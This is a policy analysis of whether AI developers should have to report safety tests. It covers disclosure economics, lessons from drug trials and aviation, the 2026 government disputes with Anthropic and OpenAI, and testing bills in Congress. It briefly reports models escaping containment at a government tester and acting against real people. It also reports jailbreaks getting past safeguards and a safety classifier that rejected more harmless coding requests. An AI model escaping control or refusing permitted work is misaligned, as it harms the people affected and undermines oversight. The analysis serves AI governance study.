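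With a reporting duty but no penalty, the total cost to the developer is now 3.3 for a private test, 3 for no test and 2.8 for a government test, so the government test is the best choice. The developer would have to reveal the result of either test, and the government's is free. Voluntary testing and mandatory reporting can therefore support each other, at least if government testers are as good as private ones and a bad result brings the same scrutiny whoever finds it.

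Whether the duty discourages testing depends heavily on the cost of scrutiny. If that cost falls from 4 to 2, a private test under the duty costs 0.5 + 0.2 × 12 = 2.9, which is less than 3, so the developer tests even without a penalty. The same is true for any cost of scrutiny below 2.5. A law that sends results to a few officials in confidence may therefore discourage testing much less than one that makes them public.

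With scrutiny back at 4, varying the probability of danger gives a more worrying result. Without the duty, the developer tests whenever it thinks the probability is above 10 percent, but the duty raises that threshold to 50 percent. A developer that saw a 40 percent chance of danger would then ship without testing, because it would lose 14 by fixing and reporting a danger, nearly as much as it would lose by shipping it.

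A reporting duty looks better if the developer already knows about a danger. Suppose its staff find one while testing something else, and fixing it would cost 20 rather than 10. Shipping the model without the fix would cost the developer only 15, so with no duty it would ship and say nothing. With a duty, officials would at least learn that the danger exists.

The developer also tests under the duty if releasing a dangerous model costs it more than 16.5. Courts can raise this cost by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under strict liability, where a company must pay for harm however careful it was. Customers know they will be compensated, so test results no longer influence what they buy. Under negligence, where a careful company pays nothing, the duty still discourages testing.

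Liability is less useful for the worst dangers. A catastrophe could cost far more than a developer owns, and a bankrupt company can't compensate everyone it has harmed. So the developer has less reason to look for such a danger than the size of the harm would suggest.

### Making the test compulsory

Polinsky and Shavell noted that if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate their products, it should make them disclose everything. The duty to disclose would not discourage testing, because companies could not choose how much to test. The EU's AI Act takes this approach, while SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

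In practice, officials can only require tests they know how to describe. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. An AI law could likewise require a standard set of questions about biological weapons and miss a new ability that the questions don't cover. The duty to report results would still give companies a reason not to investigate anything beyond the required test.

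A developer that has to test its model can still choose how thoroughly to test it. It might give its testers two days instead of two weeks, or deny them tools that a real attacker would have. *Test Design*, an economic model of certification, found that simple pass-or-fail tests tend to dominate when sellers choose the information they provide, and that raising the standard for passing could make the market work better. For AI, this is a reason for someone other than the developer to set the minimum standard for a test.

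Heavier penalties for hiding results may not help either. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modeled a seller who must pay damages to buyers if it is caught hiding its estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages or the chance of getting caught makes this seller disclose less often, likely because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more profitable.

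That mechanism doesn't apply well to SB 53, whose penalties go to the state rather than to customers. Dye's result depends on who receives the money, so it gives little reason to think that California's fines encourage concealment.

A reporting law can also give companies a reason to test more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which examines placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, notes that these assessments can supply evidence for reports the companies already owe, such as the regular summaries of risk from internal use under SB 53. In the worked example, using a test this way would lower its net cost, and a reduction of just over 0.3 would be enough to make the developer test under the reporting duty.

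The same paper suggests that developers might negotiate exit clauses, which would let them withdraw from an evaluation before any results are published. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, such a clause would make more companies willing to start an evaluation, since they could withhold a bad result. But readers would learn less from the absence of a published result, because they couldn't tell whether a company had withdrawn or had never invited evaluators. An evaluator could solve part of this problem by announcing each evaluation when it starts.

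### What happened when drug companies had to report

Clinical trials provide some of the best evidence on whether companies obey a duty to report. A 2007 US law requires companies and researchers to register many drug and device trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, and to post the results there. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, registration is due within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and a summary of the results is due within 12 months of the trial's main completion date.

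The law took a decade to become fully effective. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not fine violators until the government issued a further rule in 2016, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*. Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, which tracks compliance on its website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, considers the law to have effectively come into force for trials whose results were due after January 2018. The institute built the site because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance.

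The most encouraging figures come from *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, a study of neuropsychiatric drugs. It compared trials from before and after the law applied:

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Trials registered | 65 of 101 (64%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Trials with results on the registry | 10 of 101 (10%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
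| Trials without a positive result that went unpublished or had a misleading write-up | 17 of 29 (59%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

This is roughly what supporters of a reporting duty would hope for, but the sample is small and favourable. It includes only trials behind drugs that the FDA approved, and those drugs' makers had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the agency.

Compliance across the whole industry is worse. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. The agency complained that companies often hide negative results, which makes medical products look safer and more effective than they are.

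A company that fails to report trial results risks a large fine, but it can reasonably guess that the chance of one is low. The FDA can fine a violator up to $10,000 a day, according to *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. At that rate, a company would owe more after 101 days than SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a violation. But in its March reminders, the FDA only asked for voluntary compliance. It sent its latest formal noncompliance letters in October, to two companies, according to Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

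Results on the registry may also be unreliable. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined late-stage trials that appeared in leading journals over 18 months. For 74 percent of them, at least one result in the journal differed from the registry. A discrepancy can be an innocent mistake, but readers could notice it only because they had two accounts to compare, and AI developers usually publish only one.

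None of these figures shows whether the duty made companies run fewer trials. The survey of disclosure research suggests, for example, that a drug company might limit its studies of side effects because it would have to publish the findings. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the number of studies supporting each new drug has fallen steadily since 2016, and that the most common number from 2017 was one.

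The timing fits the theory, since fines became possible in the same period. But the FDA was also becoming more flexible about the evidence it accepted, which is a simpler explanation for why companies submitted less. Kaplan's data can't separate the two causes.

Drug regulation also shows how required tests can run late. The FDA sometimes lets a company finish studies of safety or effectiveness after a product goes on sale. Hilzenrath's *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (2026) reported from the agency's records that many of these studies are behind schedule or overdue. But RAPS's *Study* (2026) describes research that found companies had completed such studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that needed them, and had published most of the results. Both can be true, because a company can finish a study years late. A late test is almost useless for an AI model that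 its developer may replace within months.

A duty to report results could discourage testing more in AI than the drug figures suggest. A drug company can't sell a new drug without running trials, so a reporting duty is unlikely to stop it from testing altogether. An AI developer in the United States, however, can release a model without government approval.

Companies also register trials before anyone knows the results, so outsiders can see when results are overdue. This is how the FDA could count the missing 29.6 percent. AI developers don't register their tests in advance, so nobody outside could calculate a similar figure for them. A developer can also run an AI test in an afternoon and repeat it with slightly different settings until the result looks acceptable, which is hard to do with a trial of 3,000 patients.

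The drug law doesn't cover early exploration either. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that most of the registry's 500,000 studies fall outside the reporting requirement, including phase 1 drug trials, which are usually the first in humans. Researchers can therefore explore without publishing everything. But an AI model can do harm even at this stage, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

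### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation combines mandatory accident reporting with a voluntary system that protects people who report lesser events. The voluntary system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit high ground on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident there. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

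The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish pilots. NASA takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, removes details that could identify them, and publishes the lessons.

The FAA may not use these reports to take action against the people who filed them, unless the reports concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, a pilot who filed a report within ten days will usually still avoid a fine or a suspended licence, provided the violation was not deliberate and the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years. This kind of protection is called a safe harbour.

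People have sent in more than two million reports since 1976, which shows that many of them trust the system. But nobody knows how many events went unreported, so the compliance rate is unknown. The total therefore can't show whether protected voluntary reporting works better than the legal duty in drug research, where officials can at least count the missing results.

A safe harbour would promise leniency to a company that finds and reports a danger in its own model. If this cut the cost of scrutiny from 4 to 2, the developer in the worked example would test despite the duty to report. Officials control only part of that cost, though, because they can waive a fine but can't stop customers from leaving if the news gets out. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of the public record but doesn't promise leniency to a company that reports itself.

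There is good reason to doubt that AI would get the same results as aviation. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude usually notices the mistake without looking for it and only has to decide whether to report it, whereas a developer must first decide to run a test. Aviation's two million reports are therefore evidence that protection encourages people to report what they already know, but much weaker evidence that it encourages companies to look for problems.

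Anonymity is also easier to preserve among hundreds of thousands of pilots than among half a dozen developers. If an anonymous report said that a leading model had escaped from a certain kind of test environment, competitors might be able to work out which company was involved. And pilots have an unusually personal interest in safety, because they could die in a crash.

A safe harbour can also protect conduct that deserves punishment. The FAA's rule deals with this by excluding deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. An AI version would need similar limits, or a company could release a model it knew was dangerous, file a report and claim protection. The safe harbour could, for example, cover only dangers that the developer reported and fixed before release.

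### What competition does

The simplest way competition discourages testing is by making delay more costly. Suppose that the developer in the worked example has a close rival, and that delaying its launch to test would cost it 0.6 in lost sales. Even with no reporting duty, the cost of testing rises from 2.5 to 3.1, just above the cost of not testing, so the developer skips the test. Modest competition can therefore deter testing, as a duty to report can.

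The penalty of 1 is still enough to make testing the better choice in this case, because a developer loses 3.9 by testing under the duty and 4 by not testing. If every rival also has to stop and test, the delay hurts each of them less, since none can use the time to get ahead. This gives a legal requirement an advantage over voluntary testing, but only a partial one if some rivals are in countries without the rule, which was President Trump's worry about China.

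Competition also affects what companies do with a bad result. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argued that there was still a lot of room for game-theoretic models of AI evaluations, and that economists' work on monitoring and testing was a good starting point. Ding (2026) has since modelled one such problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. A public warning about a dangerous ability helps defenders, but it also suggests to competitors that the company has made progress.

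In Ding's main example, Anthropic warned the public by announcing Claude Mythos Preview, but also revealed to rivals how far it had got. OpenAI expanded its own programme for trusted cybersecurity users shortly afterwards, though Ding cautions that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that developers react to news of progress in general. OpenAI has reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

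In the model, one company has run a safety evaluation and may have verified evidence of a danger. If it publishes a warning, defenders fix the weakness and the risk of an accident falls. A rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. Doing so would raise the risk, and the rival does it only if it thinks the company is probably ahead. The most advanced companies have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often than others with the same evidence.

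Ding works through an example in which 20 percent of evaluations find a danger, and 70 percent of the companies that find one are technically advanced. A company benefits from reporting through reduced accident risk and any reward that outsiders offer. The table compares two values of this benefit, then adds a confidential channel visible to defenders but not to rivals.

| | Public warnings only, reporting worth 4 | Public warnings only, reporting worth 7 | Confidential channel added, public reporting worth 4 |
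|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced companies that report a danger | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other companies that report a danger | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident probability, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

Larger rewards for public warnings produce more of them, but eventually make an accident more likely because the rival speeds up after each one. The confidential channel works much better because advanced companies can alert defenders without alerting the rival, and those that still go public cause much less of a race. The changes in accident risk are small compared with the example's average risk of 3.6 percent, and they depend on invented inputs, so their direction matters more than their size.

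Ding's result also complicates the case for safe harbours. If a company warns only because it wants to avoid an accident, its willingness to accept a competitive disadvantage shows that the warning does more good than harm. Its willingness doesn't show this if it is also seeking publicity or legal protection. Protecting companies that report is therefore safer when their reports are kept from rivals, as they could be under a confidential scheme.

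With the same numbers, a law that made every company with evidence of a danger publish it would always lead the rival to speed up, and the accident probability would rise by 0.2 percentage points. If the evidence instead went to defenders in confidence, the probability would fall by 0.4 points, even if confidential reports reached fewer defenders than public ones. That favours confidential reports for dangers in unreleased models, which is how SB 53 handles summaries of risk from internal use. Secrecy matters less once a model is on sale, because competitors can then study it themselves.

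But the model assumes that the company has already run the evaluation, so it can't show how many companies would stop testing under either duty. Ding warns that a mandatory rule may change which evaluations companies run, and suggests requiring confidential logs of those evaluations, held by an oversight body or outside evaluator. The logs would serve some of the same purpose as drug trial registration. If a developer ran 40 tests and reported on 31, an official could see the gap and ask about the other nine.

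## Can a developer refuse, and what can the government do after a bad result?

No US law in force requires a developer to give an unreleased model to federal testers. A company can turn down CAISI or stay out of the June 2026 access scheme without paying a fine. But the federal government is a large customer and controls exports, so a company that legally refuses may still lose sales.

### What a developer may lose by declining

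| Possible loss | Evidence from 2026 | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | The Pentagon cut off Anthropic for keeping limits on military use | Documented, but not as a penalty for refusing a test |
| Influence over who gets early access | The June order lets participating developers help choose trusted partners | The offer is documented, but its value is conjecture |
| Officials' goodwill | Anthropic did not withdraw a model when officials asked, and they restricted it the same day | Documented for refusing to act on a finding, conjecture for refusing a test |
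| Protection from stricter rules | None | Conjecture |

A developer that declines to join the scheme still chooses its own early customers, so it loses influence over early access only if officials restrict the model anyway. Joining could even reduce its control over who gets access. After OpenAI cooperated with the government in June, officials vetted its customer list.

The government's goodwill is probably a stronger reason for developers to cooperate. After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, a person familiar with the matter predicted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that companies "will not screw with the White House". An administration official added that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release, although the June order had made such reviews optional ten days earlier. Anthropic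 had also just filed for a public share sale. Bove (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could hinder the sale.

Companies may hope that wide participation will make a testing law seem unnecessary, but the order offers no such bargain.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The best-documented punishment of a developer came from a dispute over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's main model, not over safety testing. The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

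In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it told the company to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential.

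Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. Hegseth made a formal determination of risk on 3 March. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

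### What Title I could compel

Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the Defense Production Act, which can force a company to do business with the government and not just hand over information, as under Title VII. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes three Title I powers:

- The president can put government orders ahead of a company's other customers, which is routine in defense procurement.
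- He can require a company to accept a contract.
- He can allocate goods and services on conditions he sets, a power that presidents have barely used since the Korean War.

The law is clearest when the government wants a product that a company already sells. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without the two restrictions was the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the product and it sold no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the demand would raise free-speech questions. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, but his analysis treats the government's arguments fairly.

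Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, was more sceptical of the government's position. He told Grantham-Philips that no government had used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make a company produce something it considered unsafe (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

The distinction between existing and new products would also matter if officials tried to use Title I to get a model for testing. They could probably get priority over other customers for a model already on sale. An unreleased model would be harder to get, because companies may normally reject a priority order for an item they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. As of February, the Act's latest extension ran only to September 2026, so any later use depends on Congress renewing it.

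The Pentagon used the supply-chain label instead. Rozenshtein had warned that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behavior. The company did not give in, but one with less money or a greater need for defense work might have.

### Two court rulings

The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had penalized it without first giving it a chance to respond. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after the ban, which Lin thought inconsistent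 with a real fear of sabotage. She permanently blocked the designation challenged in her court but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, MeriTalk reported.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other designation, which was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national-security risk.

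The judges disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon's reasons, but their rulings can both be in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, but cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases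 since 2018.

The Pentagon has an interest in knowing that a supplier will not limit lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty about this. But that uncertainty is mainly a reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin allowed. It does not explain why a company that sells trucks to the Pentagon should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

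### What the dispute means for firms that share models

A developer can let CAISI test a model without committing to military work, and Anthropic's testing relationship continued through the dispute. From about late April, while it was suing the Pentagon, the company worked with the White House, the Commerce Department and national-security agencies on the approach behind the June order. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reported that the company added a new model to its government platform in September.

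However, Anthropic's earlier openness did not protect it. The Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and had identified no supply-chain risk before March. A developer therefore can't assume that good relations with the officials who test its models will help in a dispute with other officials.

The appeals ruling could also make it riskier to refuse a test, mainly for companies that sell to the military. If courts defer heavily to the defense secretary about risk, the Pentagon could exclude a company by arguing that officials had been unable to inspect its model. That argument would be easier to make than the one against Anthropic, whose models officials had already vetted. No official has publicly made it.

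### Who can act on a bad result

If a test goes badly, the developer usually decides what to do about it.

| US arrangement | Who learns of a bad result | Who may act under it | Who can delay release under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI and the developer; the rules for other agencies are not public | The developer | The developer, as far as the public terms show |
| June 2026 access scheme | The agencies involved, and the developer "as appropriate" | The NSA director can label the model; the developer decides on fixes | The developer |
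| California's SB 53 | The public, or only state officials for internal risks and incidents | The attorney general can seek a penalty for a breach | The developer, which must follow its own framework |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The company's auditors, managers and board committee | The company | The company |

Biden's 2023 order did not let officials delay a release either, and the 2026 order's section on frontier models does not authorize preclearance. SB 53 comes closest to requiring a delay. If a company's framework promises to hold back any model above a certain danger level, releasing such a model would break the law, but the state could seek a penalty only after the release.

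Officials who want to stop a release therefore have to persuade the developer or use a power that these arrangements don't provide, and in June 2026 they did both.

### Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that it had given the government the date several times and heard no objection. Two days after the launch, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials.

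The two sides describe the next day differently. Officials claimed they spent hours asking Anthropic to deal with the problem. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that they asked Amodei to fix the model or withdraw it, and that he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a source familiar with Anthropic, who said the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national-security threat. In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to act and it left the model up. The export-control letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and customers had lost access by about 10 p.m.

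The government has not published the letter. Its legal basis was most likely a 2018 export-control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but it had never used one to cut off every foreign national.

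Everyone lost access to the models, even though the directive did not forbid sales to Americans, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. A developer that served only a few verified American organizations could have continued to serve them. Mythos 5 returned on 26 June under a roughly similar arrangement, for more than 100 US companies and agencies.

The public evidence suggests that officials overreacted to Amazon's finding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the response was disproportionate. But the government may have known more. Nolan relayed a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked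 group of using the same bypass, though Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also made Fable reject more harmless coding requests. After its refusal, Anthropic promised the government more early access than before to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government testing.

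Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, because governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. Anthropic has an interest in a low score, so the scale would be more credible if someone else did the scoring.

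### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

In late June, the White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

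OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model's strongest version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. That kept it below "critical", the most dangerous level for hacking in OpenAI's framework. Officials were therefore more cautious than the framework required, although OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model.

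The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. OpenAI began the general release on 9 July.

It is unclear how much control officials had during those 13 days. In a memo to staff, reported by KEYT, Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Quartz reported that the administration approved the wider release, but the White House had denied either approving or disapproving it. Without a published decision, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could have launched earlier over officials' objections, though the company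 had good reason not to try after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before.

### Models withheld from Britain

In the clearest reported case of developers withholding models from government testers, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from UK AISI until US systems were secure, according to a report relayed in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly noted that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

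UK AISI had no legal right to test, so it could do nothing about this. The request may have protected American networks for a while, but it also kept the models from the government testers who publish the most about their findings.

Developers sometimes delay models for longer on their own initiative. On 30 November, Anthropic put off its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against hacking, a delay more than three times as long as OpenAI's limited preview. Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Companies will evidently accept a costly delay when they believe the danger is real, but Anthropic did not believe this in Fable's case.

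### Leaks, theft and secrecy

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving a government access to their models. Testers often get versions with reduced safeguards, so a thief who stole a tester's login might get a better hacking tool than any customer has. A thief could also use the model's answers to train a copy, a method called distillation. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* described distillation as one danger if China had gained access to Mythos. The risk is smaller when testers use a model over a network, because they never hold the weights. In August, UK AISI failed to contain models it was testing, and they acted against real people. The accident wasn't a leak, but it showed that government testers can lose control of a model too.

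Developers may also fear that officials will use a test result against them. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the Fable directive could discourage companies from being open with the government. The risk is real, but keeping quiet offers limited protection once a model is on sale. The finding that led to Fable's shutdown came from Amazon, so Anthropic could not have prevented the shutdown by telling officials less.

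The public has the opposite worry, that it learns too little, because CAISI publishes little about its tests of American models. CAISI researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but it was Anthropic that announced this verdict. If only the company publishes the government's opinion, readers can't tell whether it left out less favorable findings.

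Testing also brings officials and companies closer together. Anthropic has offered staff and computing power, which would help an underfunded agency but also make it depend on a company it is supposed to assess. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a government ownership stake. A government that owned part of OpenAI would profit from the release of OpenAI models it was testing, and might also gain from delaying a competitor's models.

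Investors also dislike the uncertainty. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

The danger of leaks justifies withholding working attacks, model weights and secret test questions. It is a much weaker reason to hide that officials asked for a delay, which law they relied on, or what the developer had to fix. UK AISI has published how long its experts needed to break a model's safeguards, but not how they did it. Just Security suggested that Commerce publish guidance describing the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and whether other models were likely to share the weakness. It also noted that unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI, the department may be able to act only through private orders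 to one company at a time.

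## Could a law require government testing as well as reports?

Congress could require government testing as well as reports, but its most detailed bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would not give government testers the right to run a model. It would instead make the largest developers hire private assessors licensed by the government and give those assessors access to their systems. Senators have discussed a larger role for officials, but only in a set of principles and in a draft that its negotiators had not published by mid-September.

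Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. President Trump, who prefers voluntary arrangements, can veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A testing law will still need either his consent or many Republican votes.

### What each proposal would compel

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, days after Trump signed his order on voluntary access. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the bill's main requirement, that every frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue publish a safety framework. These companies would also have to hire a licensed private verifier, according to Obernolte's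 *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

In July the same sponsors introduced a revised plan as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which shares jurisdiction with the Science Committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September and, after the attack on Hugging Face, new language on containing models. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Until then, the July bill is the latest version with published text.

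A second House group published its plans on the same day. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the SAFE AI Act, which is still an outline and so creates no legal duties yet. One of its sponsors, Don Beyer, had joined Rep. Lori Trahan in September to press House leaders for immediate action (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

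In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed the terms from a Reuters report. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks and published her own six-point framework on 7 October. The Democratic majority puts her in line to chair the committee.

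| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who would test or assess | What officials could do about a dangerous model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Publish a framework and hire a verifier | Licensed private verifiers | Seek penalties of up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft, since revised |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish frameworks and model reports, report incidents, undergo audits and assessments | Private auditors and licensed assessors | Seek penalties, or suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | In committee; update announced on 19 November |
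| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | In dispute | Block a release, subject to challenge in court | No published text as of September |
| Cantwell framework | Meet NIST standards, undergo continuous testing, disclose risks and incidents | Government and outside testers | Undecided | Principles only |
| Lieu–Moran "kill switch" bill | Keep the ability to shut a model down | Nobody | Order a shutdown in certain emergencies | Introduced on 23 July |

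None of the five clearly requires official approval for every new model. The Senate draft comes closest, but under the reported terms officials would intervene against particular models they judged unsafe.

### Who would choose the assessor

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

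The spending test covers well-funded start-ups with few customers, which are exempt from the main duties of California's SB 53. But a company that had spent $15 billion and earned $3 billion would not meet the revenue test, so it would avoid the toughest requirement even if it had the most capable model in the world.

Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

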